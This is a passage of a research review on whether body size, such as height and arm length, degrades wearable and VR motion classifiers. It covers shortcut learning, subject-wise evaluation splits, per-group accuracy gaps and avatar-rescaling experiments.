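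A feature is more available to a classifier when it produces larger numerical differences or appears in more of the inputs. In the arm-swing example, the slow and fast swings differ by 3.52 on the accelerometer and only 0.8 on the gyroscope, simply because of the units. Putting the channels on a common scale, as most software does, removes that advantage but not the effect of repetition. All 43 features in the phone study by Weiss and Lockhart came from the accelerometer, so anything that changes acceleration would appear in many of them at once.

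Several theoretical papers reach similar conclusions by other means. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first pick up the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it correlates with the true label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a simple condition for an idealised network. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the training examples follow the correlation, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start of training when

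$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the signal strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. In the clinic example $\alpha$ is 0.8, so the height signal would have to be at least 1.67 times as strong as the symptom's. If height were unrelated to diagnosis, $\alpha$ would be 0.5, the left side would be zero, and the network would have no reason to start with height.

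A classifier may also rely on body size because uncorrected features are simpler. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network trained on data where the label depends on a combination of two inputs but also correlates with a simpler cue. It proves that the simpler cue dominates when this correlation is as strong as possible. Motion data are often similar. Correcting for body size usually means combining two measurements, such as subtracting headset height from controller height or dividing an acceleration by arm length, whereas the uncorrected feature is available directly.

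Nearly all of these results come from images, artificial data or mathematical models. They make it likely that motion classifiers have the same tendency, but they don't show how strong it is for height or arm length.

### Why few participants make this worse

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length has two parts: the bits needed to describe the rule, $L$, and the bits needed to correct its mistakes, which come to $D$ per example. A simple shortcut has a small $L$ and a larger $D$. The more complicated robust rule becomes the better choice only when the number of examples exceeds

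$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{robust}}}$$

If the robust rule takes 200 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the learner switches to it at 2,000 examples. In the arm-swing example the saving is zero, because all the volunteers have arms of the same length and the accelerometer rule never makes a mistake. $N^*$ is then infinite, so more data from the same volunteers would never lead a learner to a rule that allows for arm length. Adding a few people with longer arms would, because the accelerometer rule would misclassify their slow swings.

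The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but windows of motion data are not. If ten people each supply 1,000 windows, the classifier has 10,000 examples of movement but only ten heights.

When a dataset includes only a few people, their heights can correlate with the labels by chance. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 10 male patients and 10 male controls from populations with identical heights. If heights vary as much as they do among US men, the two groups' averages will differ by 4 cm or more about 24% of the time. With 100 men in each group, the chance is about 1 in 5,000.

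Having many features makes the problem worse. With five patients and five controls, an irrelevant trait has a 2 in 252 (0.8%) chance of separating the groups perfectly. If a classifier has 50 such features, as many as Riaz and colleagues computed for each step, the chance that at least one separates the groups perfectly is 33%. With ten people in each group, the chance for 50 features falls to 0.05%. Real features are correlated, so the true figures would be lower, but larger groups would still reduce the risk.

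Studies of large activity datasets disagree on how much the number of people matters. *Scaling laws in wearable human activity recognition* (2025) found that adding users improved performance more steeply than adding data per user. *Scaling Wearable Foundation Models* (2024) found that total hours mattered more and that fewer people with more hours each gave similar results, though it still recommends increasing both. Both papers measured overall performance, and a dataset can have enough hours for good average accuracy while including hardly anyone with a 0.62 m arm.

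## How much accuracy is lost on people absent from the training data?

Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) found in *HARENA* that, across 29 public datasets, classifiers typically score about 15 points out of 100 lower on new people than on people in the training data. The loss ranges from 4 points on the easiest recordings to 50 on the hardest. Many published accuracies do not reflect this loss at all, because the researchers tested their classifier on the same people who supplied the training data.

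### Record-wise and subject-wise splits

Suppose ten people each supply 1,000 windows of motion data. In a record-wise split, the researcher shuffles all 10,000 windows and divides them into ten equal groups, so each group holds about 100 windows from every person. The classifier trains on nine groups and labels the tenth, and the researcher repeats this until every group has been the test set. Whenever the classifier labels a window, it has already trained on about 900 others from the same person.

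A subject-wise split puts all of a person's windows in either the training set or the test set. In its most thorough form, leave-one-subject-out, the classifier trains on the 9,000 windows from nine people and labels the 1,000 from the tenth. Each person is held out once, and papers usually report the average of the ten accuracies. With larger datasets, researchers often hold out several people at a time to reduce computation.

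The arm-swing program from the previous section shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Nine of the ten volunteers now have 0.50 m arms, and the tenth is the man with 0.62 m arms. Under a record-wise split, some of his swings are always in the training data, so the cut-off falls between his slow swings (9.92 m/s²) and the others' fast ones (11.52 m/s²), and the program classifies every swing correctly. Under leave-one-subject-out, the cut-off drops back to 9.76 m/s² when he is left out, so the program mistakes his slow swings for fast ones and his accuracy is 50%. Everyone else still gets 100%, so the average is 95%.

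A record-wise test is reasonable for a product that will train on each owner's movements, but it doesn't measure how accurate a product will be for new users without that training. It can also give a high score to a classifier that recognises the person instead of the action. Checking for this requires a separate test.

### Why overlapping windows add to the inflation

If five-second windows start 0.2 seconds apart, each shares 4.8 seconds, or 96% of its readings, with the next. In a record-wise split into ten piles, each neighbour of a test window has a 90% chance of being in the training data, so about 99% of test windows have at least one immediate neighbour there. A classifier can then do well just by finding that near-duplicate.

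*Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) was an early measurement of both effects, using accelerometer recordings of 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises. For a nearest-neighbour classifier and a decision tree, the record-wise split raised the F1 score (a measure similar to accuracy) by about 10% on average, and by 16% when the windows overlapped. The scores of two simpler classifiers barely changed. One of them stores only a single average for each exercise, so it cannot store any one person's habits.

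Later that year, *A Quantitative Comparison of Overlapping and Non-Overlapping Sliding Windows* (Dehghani, Sarbishei and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison on 94 people wearing an armband. The inflation was 11% without overlap and 21% with it. In the subject-wise tests, overlap produced about nine times as much data but made almost no difference to the score, so most of the benefit that engineers had seen from overlapping windows came from duplicated data.

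The difference can be large even when windows don't overlap. In *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, Pebrianto (2026) ran the same neural network under both kinds of split on two smartphone datasets, UCI-HAR and KU-HAR. The inflation was larger on KU-HAR, where the windows did not overlap. Pebrianto measured macro-F1, which scores each activity on both missed and false detections, then averages the scores so that rare activities count as much as common ones. The table adds three other comparisons, with all scores out of 100. The PAMAP2 figures come from *Human Activity Recognition* (2024), and the gym figures come from an older study that Dehghani and colleagues cite.

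| Recordings | People | Measure | Record-wise split | Subject-wise split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR, 6 everyday activities | 30 | Macro-F1 | 96.7 | 93.5 |
| Fitness exercises, best classifier | 17 | F1 | 96 | 89 |
| KU-HAR, 18 activities | 89 | Macro-F1 | 89.4 | 80.1 |
| PAMAP2, household and sports activities | 8 | Accuracy | 89 | 76 |
| Gym activities | 21 | Accuracy | 94.6 | 56.3 |

The KU-HAR row may be less reliable, because Burzer and colleagues excluded that dataset from their benchmark over its quality. But accuracy is lower on people absent from the training data in every row.

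The same is true of a related task, estimating the force of a person's feet on the floor from markers on the body. Santos, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*, found that record-wise splits overstated the explained share of variance by 0.04 to 0.19. They had already divided every marker position by the person's height, so this simple correction for size did not remove the overstatement.

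### The loss across 29 datasets

Burzer and colleagues trained 16 neural networks and three older kinds of classifier on each of their datasets, using the same settings throughout. They held out people in up to ten groups. In every round, they also set aside some windows from the people in the training group and removed any training windows that overlapped them. The loss is the difference in macro-F1 between the windows they set aside and the windows from new people.

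With three-second windows, the median loss was 15.0 points. The choice of classifier mattered much less. On a typical dataset, the middle half of the 19 classifiers were within 4.8 points of each other. UCI-HAR, one of the most familiar datasets in the field, had the smallest loss, at 3.9 points, close to Pebrianto's figure for the same recordings. Anyone judging from UCI-HAR alone would underestimate how much accuracy is usually lost on new people.

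The datasets with small losses came from laboratories, where volunteers followed a script with the device in a fixed place. On RealLifeHAR, which contains phone recordings from people's daily lives, the loss was 46.2 points. The largest loss, 50.5 points, was on the phone recordings in a dataset of 51 people and 18 activities.

These figures reflect more than differences between bodies, because the windows the researchers set aside came from the same recording sessions as the training windows, and usually from the same phone and pocket.

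The loss was almost unrelated to the number of people in a dataset (correlation −0.07, across datasets of 4 to 94 people), so a large number of participants doesn't guarantee good results on a new person. Adding people to a given dataset may still help, because the datasets compared here differ in many other ways. The one with 94 people, for example, also mixes several devices and body positions, and its loss was 37.8 points.

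### Construction workers

VTT-ConIoT is a public dataset of construction work. Thirteen adults aged 25 to 55 performed 16 tasks in a laboratory, including painting, cleaning and climbing, with sensors at the hip, upper back and hand. Two papers reported accuracies of up to 98.55% and 99.91% on this dataset, but neither stated whether the people used for testing were absent from the training data.

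Ul Haq, Brusey and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition*, tested six standard classifiers on the same recordings using leave-one-subject-out validation, which tests each person with a model trained only on the others. They computed 147 features from each five-second window. The best classifier, a support vector machine, averaged 77.5% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing. Per-person accuracy ranged from 61.9% to 88.7%, with the three lowest scores at or below 70.5% and the three highest above 86%.

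The difference between 99% and 77.5% may not come entirely from the split, because the classifiers differ too. The published figures come from neural networks, which Ul Haq and colleagues did not rerun. Their own neural network reached only 55.7% on new people. Another team, also using a neural network, reported 98.68% when it held out people in groups and 91.20% under strict leave-one-subject-out. This is odd, because leave-one-subject-out trains on more people and should score slightly higher, not seven points lower. If the 91.20% is correct, the best methods lose less accuracy on new people than 77.5% suggests. The team that created the dataset got 78% with a support vector machine, so 77.5% seems reliable for that method at least.

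The size of the loss also depends on window length and the choice of sensors, not just on the people. Lengthening the window from two seconds to ten raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 82.2%. Using only the back sensor, with five-second windows, lowered it to 67.9%.

The researchers then added the first 30% of the held-out person's recording of each task to the training set. Average accuracy for the four weakest participants rose from 68.4% to 85.2%. The number of windows implies that each person did each task for about a minute, so the added data came to only a little less than 20 seconds per task, or about five minutes for all sixteen.

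Some of this gain may disappear once the worker takes the sensors off and puts them back on. The calibration and test data came from the same minute of the same session, so the classifier also learned how the sensors sat on that person that day. Ul Haq and colleagues report the gain only for the four people with the lowest accuracy, and they are inconsistent about who these are. User 3 is among the lowest three in one list but missing from the lowest four in another.

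### Older adults

If the loss varies between individuals, it may also vary between groups. *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults* (Khayami, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 younger people (average age 30) with 13 older people (average age 71). All wore a smartwatch, and the task was to use ten seconds of wrist acceleration to identify whether the wearer was lying, sitting, standing, walking or running.

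The researchers ran leave-one-subject-out tests separately within each age group, so every score is for a new person from the same age group as the training data. Six neural network designs had macro-F1 scores of 75.8 to 81.5 points on the younger group and 34.4 to 57.1 on the older one. Each design scored between 23.9 and 44.6 points lower on the older group. The designs that did best on younger people were not the best on older people.

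The gap between the younger and older groups depended heavily on the network's input. The simplest network, which took raw accelerations as input, scored 41.4 points lower on the older group. The researchers then replaced the raw input with features from a larger network, which another team had pretrained on UK Biobank wrist recordings without activity labels. The recordings came from more than 100,000 adults, 45% of them aged 65 or over. The researchers kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. The older group's score doubled from 34.4 to 69.5, while the younger group's rose by only about six points, which narrowed the gap to 12.1 points.

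Pretraining on UK Biobank may have helped the older group for reasons other than the dataset's age range, because its recordings are also far more numerous and, like the older group's, come from everyday life. A set of 32 hand-picked features had already raised the older group's score to 56.1 without pretraining. When Khayami and colleagues trained on a third dataset and tested on both groups, the gap narrowed less, from 32.4 to 19.3 points. Pretraining helped older people significantly more than younger ones in the leave-one-subject-out comparison ($p < 0.0001$), but not significantly more in the test across datasets ($p = 0.46$).

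The groups differ in more than age. The younger people performed set activities outdoors, under supervision. The older people wore the watch for a week of ordinary life, and the researchers labeled their activities using a thigh sensor and spoken reports. "Walking" in the older group included walking the dog and shopping, while in the younger group it was almost entirely leisure walking.

The mix of activities also affects the gap between older and younger people. Lying down made up less than 2% of the older group's windows, yet it counts for a fifth of the macro-F1 score. The network design with the smallest gap scored 13 on lying down for older people and 70 for younger people. Leaving lying down out of the average shrinks that design's gap from about 24 points to about 15.

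One 62-year-old took part in the younger group's study, under the same outdoor conditions. Accuracy for this person was 21 points above the older group's average but still below the younger group's. This suggests that both age and recording conditions contribute to the gap, but one person is very weak evidence.

The researchers also looked for differences in how the older people moved. The average feature values differed no more between age groups than between datasets. But while walking, the older people varied more from one another in the strength and rhythm of their movements. This variation makes it harder for a single classifier to work accurately across the group, even if the group's average is not unusual.

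### Separating the person from the device

*In Shift and In Variance* (Khaked, Oishi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to vary one factor at a time. Sixteen people each wore five sensors, three on the right wrist and two on the left, both while walking on a treadmill and while preparing a salad. The sensors were of two makes, Empatica and Bluesense, and one sat at a 45-degree angle to the others. Three neural networks classified each two-second window of data as walking or not walking.

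All five sensors recorded the same movements, so when the researchers trained a network on one sensor and tested it on another, they knew the person hadn't moved differently for the second sensor. They always tested on a person who was not in the training data. The average F1 score was about 0.86 when training and testing used the same sensor, and the table shows how far it fell when the conditions changed.

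| Change between training and testing | Fall in average F1 |
|---|---|
| Other wrist, Bluesense sensors | 0.45 |
| Other wrist, Empatica sensors | 0.12 |
| Trained on Bluesense, tested on Empatica | 0.35 |
| Trained on Empatica, tested on Bluesense | 0.17 |
| Sensor turned by 45 degrees | Under 0.05 in one direction, about 0.06 to 0.16 in the other |

The two makes of device also take readings at different rates, 100 and 64 per second, so changing the device meant converting the data as well. Even so, switching wrists or devices can reduce accuracy more than testing on new people typically does.

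Khaked and colleagues found a similar fall in recordings of 33 fitness exercises. Volunteers did the exercises once with sensors they had put on themselves and once with sensors the researchers had placed. Training on the self-placed sensors and testing on the researcher-placed ones lowered the F1 score from 0.76 to 0.44 on the right forearm, and from 0.78 to 0.55 on the left. Some volunteers had worn the sensor further up the arm, which changes the radius of the swing much as a shorter arm would. But others had worn it upside down, so the result can't be used to estimate the effect of arm length.

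The researchers could not swap one person for another as they swapped sensors, but they did score each person separately. Three of the sixteen people scored about 0.4, no better than guessing, and all three had held on to the treadmill's side rails. If the average was 0.86, the other thirteen must have averaged about 0.96, so most of the errors came from these three. When the researchers tested one rail-holder, the training data included the other two, but they were outnumbered by the thirteen people who walked with their arms free.

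A hand holding a rail doesn't swing, whatever the length of the arm. The three participants were aged 26, 71 and 74, so age doesn't explain their scores either. Khaked and colleagues list every participant's age, sex and weight, but not height, so we can't check whether body size accounts for any of the remaining differences. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that the participants with the lowest accuracy may have differed from the rest in movement, body shape or working style, but they did not test whether any of these was related to accuracy.

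## How much of that loss comes from body size?

Nobody seems to have measured this directly. A literature search found no experiment that trained a classifier on people within one height range and compared its accuracy on new people inside and outside that range. The search did not cover arm length separately, or classifiers trained on adults and used by children, so there may be relevant work on either.

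The gap may come partly from how researchers divide up the problem. Cai and colleagues list four things that can change between training and use: the users, the devices, the sensor positions and the activities. In that scheme, a new user is a single kind of change, whether the person is taller, older or walks differently.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Some researchers have checked whether accuracy varies with body measurements, and others have trained classifiers on people of similar build to see if that helps.

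### Height and accuracy in 40 older adults

*Performance of thigh-mounted triaxial accelerometer algorithms in objective quantification of sedentary behaviour* (Wullems, Verschueren and colleagues, 2017) reports a study of 40 people who wore accelerometers on their thighs. They averaged 73.5 years old and 167 cm tall. The researchers measured their oxygen use during ten activities, from lying down to brisk treadmill walking. Four programs then classified every ten seconds of data as sedentary, standing, light activity, or moderate-to-vigorous activity. Three of the programs applied simple cut-offs to the amount of acceleration and the angle of the thigh. The fourth was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, using 55 features. The researchers tested the programs on each person after fitting them to the other 39.

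They then checked whether accuracy varied with any of twelve personal characteristics, including age, sex, weight and height. None made a detectable difference for the random forest. For the three cut-off programs, only height did, and only for standing, where its correlation with accuracy was 0.39.

The programs were more accurate for taller people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the cause were mechanical. The sensor sat halfway down the thigh, so it was farther from the hip in taller people, and the same leg movement should have produced more acceleration. Small movements while standing should then have been mistaken for light activity more often in tall people, making the programs less accurate for them.

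Wullems and colleagues traced the result to three people, all 160 cm or shorter, for whom the programs scored 75% on standing, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. The programs did as well on ten other people of 160 cm or less as on the taller ones. All the errors came from a task in which the volunteers shuffled sideways. The correct labels depended on energy use as well as posture, and these three used so little energy while shuffling that their correct label was "standing". The programs detected movement and returned "light activity", which is arguably the better answer. Without these three people, the correlation was no longer significant.

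The results for light activity are more informative because height had more room to affect them. The programs recognised only 51% to 64% of light activity, mostly mistaking the rest for something more vigorous, and their accuracy varied a lot from person to person. One of the tasks was walking on a treadmill at 3.2 km/h, a fixed pace that should bring out differences in leg length. The researchers still found no correlation between height and accuracy.

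Still, 40 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would miss it about half the time, even before any correction for testing many characteristics. A correlation could also miss a body-size problem because a program fitted to average bodies might do worse on both the shortest and the tallest people, and the two effects would cancel out. It would have been better to test how far each person's height was from the training group's average than to test height itself.

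### A wristband that responds to fat and muscle

Body measurements can predict accuracy quite strongly when the sensor responds to tissue instead of movement. In one experiment, 21 volunteers aged 22 to 82 made a set of hand gestures while wearing a wristband with 16 pressure sensors, which detected the swelling of muscles and tendons under the skin. Two of the four classifiers were less accurate for people with a thick fold of skin and fat relative to the girth of their forearm. The correlations were −0.68 and −0.71, so this ratio accounted for up to half of the variation in accuracy for single gestures. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with a stronger grip and for those with a thicker forearm. The other two classifiers got about 99% or more of the gestures right, and their accuracy correlated only weakly with body measurements.

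This result has little to do with height or arm length, though it can look like an example of body size affecting a classifier. The researchers measured forearm and upper-arm length but tested only girth, skinfold and grip strength for correlations with accuracy. The classifiers had also been trained on every volunteer, with 60% of each person's recordings in the training data. Fat weakens the pressure signal whoever else is in the training group, so recruiting more people of the same build might not fix the problem. When the volunteers moved continuously instead of holding a gesture, none of the body measurements had more than a weak correlation with performance.

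### Does it help to train on people of similar build?

If differences in build cause errors, a classifier trained mostly on people built like the wearer should make fewer of them. Ferrari, Micucci and colleagues (2020), in *On the Personalization of Classification Models for Human Activity Recognition*, tried this on three public sets of phone recordings, with 27, 57 and 22 people. They gave each person in the training data a weight according to how similar that person was to the wearer:

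$$\text{sim}(i,j) = e^{-\gamma\, d(i,j)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between persons $i$ and $j$ in age, weight and height, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The constant $\gamma$ sets how quickly the similarity weight falls as people become less alike. At $\gamma = 0$, everyone counts equally.

For people who were not in the training data, weighting by similarity raised accuracy by about 0.9% on average, and by at most about 1.5% on any of the three datasets. When the training data included some of the wearer's own recordings, the average gain was 14.7%.

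The larger figure is probably weak evidence about the effect of build. Accuracy peaked at a $\gamma$ of around 40. At that setting, recordings from a person who matches the wearer in age and body weight but differs in height by a tenth of the dataset's range get a weight of $e^{-4}$, or about 0.02. The wearer's own recordings get a weight of 1, about 55 times as much. The formula therefore works mostly by letting the wearer's own data dominate. Ferrari and colleagues also tried a version that compared people's sensor signals instead of their bodies, and it did about equally well.

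The 0.9% gain is the relevant number, but it may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the researchers chose $\gamma$ by looking at accuracy, which tends to inflate the result, and because the gain comes from age, weight and height together. With two other kinds of classifier, the weighting made no notable difference at any setting. The number may be too low because a steep weighting discards most of the training data, and learning from fewer people could partly hide a real benefit from similar build.

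In *Real-Time Human Activity Classification Using Gait Cycle Averaging and Biometric Heuristics*, Ellison, Markovic and Yazdansepas divided 35 adults into three groups of people with similar body traits and trained a separate classifier for each group. To account for the effect of training on smaller groups, they compared the results with those for random groups of similar size. The classifiers used data from an accelerometer on the hip to distinguish several kinds of walking, jogging and stair climbing. Accuracy was 76% with everyone in one group, 80% with random groups and 85% with the best groups based on body traits.

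The best groups used age and sex. Several other successful combinations included height, but adding it made the gain smaller in all four cases where the published results allow a comparison.

| Traits used to form the groups | Gain over random groups | Gain with height added |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Age and sex | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Age and shoe size | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Age, sex and shoe size | 4.1% | 3.7% |

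Ellison and colleagues also measured leg length, the trait that should matter most for gait, but it does not appear in any of their nine best combinations. Height on its own does not appear in them either.

I would expect groups that are alike in height to be less alike in age, since there are only three groups to go round.

The table therefore shows that grouping people by age helps more than grouping them by height, but it doesn't show that height has no effect. The gains are also uncertain. Grouping by body improved accuracy by only 1.3% on average across all the combinations of traits, so the largest gains are probably due partly to luck. Random groups also did better than the whole sample, which is odd because a classifier for new people normally gets worse with less training data. The same people probably appeared in both the training and test data. If so, smaller groups would make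 it easier to match a person with their own recordings.

Fu, Tan and colleagues make the most enthusiastic case for body type in *Your Body Defines Your Fall Detection System*. They used phone recordings of 279 simulated falls and 339 everyday actions by 24 people aged 22 to 47. For each person, they tried all 8,191 possible combinations of 13 features to find the best one. People with similar builds tended to share a best combination. The researchers then formed six groups by height and BMI, picked a combination for each group, and tested it on the other five. Every group got its best results with the combination picked for it.

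The feature combinations selected for all three taller groups included a measure of rotation speed, and those for the three shorter groups did not. If three of the six groups had ended up with such a measure at random, the chance of them being the three taller ones would be one in 20. The pattern also makes some physical sense, because a tall cylinder turns more slowly than a short one as it topples.

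But the experiment is weak evidence. Each person contributed about 26 recordings, and with 8,191 combinations to choose from, some will look excellent by chance. The 24 people were split into six groups, so each group had about four people. Only seven of the 24 were women, and most of them were probably in the shorter groups, so apparent effects of height may partly be effects of sex. Fu and colleagues also split the recordings at random, so they did not test whether the features chosen for short people would work better for a new short person.

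### Men and women carrying boxes

Sex is easier to study than height because datasets nearly always record it. *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation* (Rahman, Lim and Chung, 2025) used recordings of 12 men and 10 women walking along a corridor with boxes of 4.5, 13.6 or 22.7 kg. Each person wore 12 inertial sensors, and the programs estimated the weight of the box from the person's gait. The researchers varied the share of men in the training data from 90% to 10% and always tested on people who were not in the training data.

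When the training data were 90% men, a nearest-neighbour program's average error was 1.49 kg larger for women than for men. When the data were 90% women, it did worse on men. A random forest showed the same pattern, and neither program had a significant gap when the data were balanced. A support vector machine, however, had an error 0.50 kg smaller for women when the data were balanced, and no significant gap when the data were 90% men.

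This is the closest substitute for the missing height experiment, because it changes who is in the training data and measures what happens to people unlike them. Men are taller than women on average, so some of the effect could come from limb length. But another obvious explanation is how heavy the box is relative to the carrier's weight and strength. A 22.7 kg box is 38% of the body weight of a 60 kg person and 25% of that of a 90 kg person, and the lighter person is usually weaker. Both differences would change how people walk with the box, whatever their leg length.

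The direction of the errors doesn't show how much of the loss comes from body size. A strong person may hardly change gait under a heavy box, so a program should underestimate the weight for men, who tend to be stronger. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work where this happened, but in their own results all the programs typically predicted lighter boxes for women, although both sexes carried the same weights.

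Rahman and colleagues also built a neural network that separates features related to sex from features related to load and uses only the load features for its estimate. Its average error was 3.42 kg, compared with 4.17 kg for a similar network without the separation, and the gap between the sexes shrank. The network removes whatever distinguishes the men from the women in the sample, which could be height, strength, hip shape or step rate, so this result doesn't show what caused the gap.

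### Why height is so hard to isolate

Suppose a classifier is 6 points more accurate for men than for women only because the men carried their phones in a trouser pocket and the women carried theirs in a jacket. Height has no effect on accuracy in this example, but men are about 14 cm taller on average, so a researcher who plots accuracy against height will still see a slope. With the spread of heights in the US figures and equal numbers of men and women, accuracy appears to rise by about 4 points for every 20 cm of height. The slope disappears if the researcher plots each sex separately.

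Age also makes the effect of body size hard to isolate. Older people are shorter on average, but they may also walk more cautiously or wear the device under different conditions, as they did in the comparison by Khayami and colleagues. Differences in health can also look like an effect of age. *Gait Disorder Assessment Based on a Large-Scale Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a classifier that uses WiFi signals to distinguish healthy walkers from people with a gait disorder. The classifier did noticeably worse on middle-aged people than on younger or older ones. The paper attributes this to health, because the older participants had more severe symptoms, which are easier to detect, and most of the younger ones were healthy.

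Sensor position is tied to height more mechanically. If a researcher straps the sensor halfway down every thigh, it sits farther from the hip on a longer leg. Strapping it 20 cm below the hip gives everyone the same swing radius, but places the sensor at a different point relative to the muscles and the knee. If a study used both positions on the same people, any difference between tall and short people that remained at the fixed distance would have to come from the way they move or from the motion of the rest of the body, not from the radius.

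A study can remove one of these influences by holding it constant. *An Experimental Investigation Comparing Age-Specific and Mixed-Age Models* (Bharti, Dey and colleagues, 2019) included only women, ten of them aged 65 to 75, so sex could not explain any difference between age groups. A study of height could similarly compare short and tall women of similar age and BMI. It would need to be repeated in men, because the result might not hold for them.

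A study could instead recruit a mixed group and adjust for sex statistically, but the adjustment discards about half of the variation in height, so the study would need about twice as many people for the same precision. Recruiting tall women and short men is more efficient. In the US, men's and women's heights overlap substantially between about 162 and 173 cm.

The effect of arm length is even harder to isolate, because most people with long arms are tall. A researcher would have to find people whose arms are unusually long or short for their height, or change one person's body proportions without changing anything else, which is possible only in virtual reality.

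### How big could the effect be?

Backes, Eckelt and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of daily activities using a wireless instrumented insole (WalkinSense)*, tested a pressure-sensing insole on 99 people whose height averaged 172 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. They report accuracy by activity, not by height, but their figures still allow a rough limit on the effect of height. Accuracy averaged 87%, with a standard deviation of only 5 points between people. If accuracy correlated with height at 0.3, a person 20 cm shorter or taller than average would lose about 3 points. At a correlation of 0.5, which would make height a major cause of the differences between people, the loss would be 5 points.

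The limit applies to one device and assumes a straight-line relationship. The insole also expresses pressure as a percentage of body weight, which removes one difference between bodies before classification starts. Even so, the limit is consistent with the small gain from similarity weighting and the lack of a convincing height effect in the thigh-sensor study. For adults doing everyday activities, a reasonable guess is that body size accounts for one or two points of the typical 15-point loss.

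Body size could have a larger effect than average errors suggest, because few people are very tall or very short and their errors barely change an average. The studies of correlations and similar builds also used training groups of mixed height, so they give little indication of how well a classifier trained only on short people would work on tall people.

The loss also depends on which activities the program classifies. Scale errors should mostly affect similar actions, such as slow and fast arm swings at a set pace, or gestures that a program tells apart by how far or how high the hand goes. None of the studies here tested whether arm length affects the classification of such actions.

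## What happened when researchers altered height and arm length in virtual reality?

Virtual reality lets researchers vary arm length separately from height, even though tall people nearly always have long arms. Software sets the positions of the eyes and hands of a user's virtual body, so it can lengthen the virtual arms without changing the user's age, sex, strength or habits. The tracked positions also show height and reach almost directly, which makes the data well suited to this question.

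The researchers who altered height and arm length in virtual reality were studying classifiers that identify people rather than actions. Such a classifier usually needs recordings of everyone it has to recognise, so it can't be tested on new people. The fair test is a later session with the same people, because within one session the classifier can use details like how the headset sat that day. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, found very high accuracy when little time separated the training and test recordings.

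A classifier that identifies people can legitimately use arm length, whereas an activity classifier should ignore it. If an identification classifier does use arm length, giving everyone the same virtual body should reduce its accuracy.

### Bowling and archery in a standard body

In *Understanding User Identification in Virtual Reality Through Behavioral Biometrics*, Liebers, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) recruited 14 men and two women with an average height of 178 cm. Each person bowled and shot arrows in virtual reality, then repeated both games on another day. They made 12 attempts at each game in each of four conditions: with their own proportions, with arm length equalised, with height equalised, and with both equalised.

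To equalise arm length, the system measured how far each person could move the controllers from the headset. It then rescaled the hand positions so that everyone's virtual hands were 70 cm from the head when their arms were fully stretched. To equalise height, it started everyone's viewpoint 168 cm above the virtual floor.

The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on the first day's recordings and tested them on the second day's, always within the same condition. They tried four sets of inputs with each network, which gave eight results per game and condition. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

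| Virtual body | Archery, average | Archery, best | Bowling, average | Bowling, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own proportions | 49% | 63% | 56% | 65% |
| Equal arm length | 63% | 70% | 46% | 53% |
| Equal height | 69% | 90% | 60% | 68% |
| Both equal | 75% | 86% | 54% | 67% |

In archery, people became easier to identify when their virtual bodies all had the same height and arm length. The paper reports a gain of up to 38%, meaning percentage points. In one comparison, accuracy rose from 48% to 86%, a relative increase of 79%. This gain came from equalising both height and arm length, although the introduction attributes it to equalising height. Equalising height alone never added more than 29 points.

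In bowling, by contrast, equalising arm length lowered accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 14 points, as we would expect if arm length helps to identify bowlers. Equalising height made little difference on average.

With 16 people, each person accounts for about 6 percentage points, so a few lucky or unlucky identifications can change these figures a lot. In archery, the gain from equalising both height and arm length was statistically significant for several sets of inputs. The gain from equalising height alone was not significant for any of them, including the rise from 63% to 90% that produced the paper's best result.

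### Why would identical bodies make people easier to identify?

Liebers and colleagues suggest that a network which can't use height and arm length has to learn how people move, and that movement identifies them more reliably. If so, a network that can use body size would be prone to shortcut learning. It would learn little else, because body size easily distinguishes the players on the first day, and would then do badly when posture or headset fit changes.

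The problem with this explanation is that the networks' input never included anyone's height. The researchers expressed every controller position relative to the headset, and every headset position relative to where the headset started. Moving a player's viewpoint up or down by a fixed amount changes none of these numbers. Height could still affect them indirectly, because the bowling ball sat on a pedestal 75 cm high. To reach the ball, a player's hand has to go about 105 cm below the headset if the headset is at 180 cm, but only about 85 cm below it if the headset is at 160 cm. Equalising height removes this difference only by changing how people move.

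So people may have moved differently in an altered body. One participant remarked on having to bow further down to pick up the ball. Only four of the 16 noticed anything during the games, and after the researchers explained the change, three more said they had felt it. But people can adjust their movements without noticing.

These adjustments could themselves identify people. The standard viewpoint was probably about right for players of average height, but it was lower than usual for the tallest players and higher than usual for the shortest. Each player therefore had a different mismatch, which was the same on both days. Equalising the virtual bodies may have turned differences in size into differences in movement instead of removing them.

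None of this explains why equal arm lengths helped in archery but hurt in bowling. Arm length may matter differently in archery because an archer holds the bow in one hand and draws the string with the other, but the study did not test this.

### Avatars of other heights

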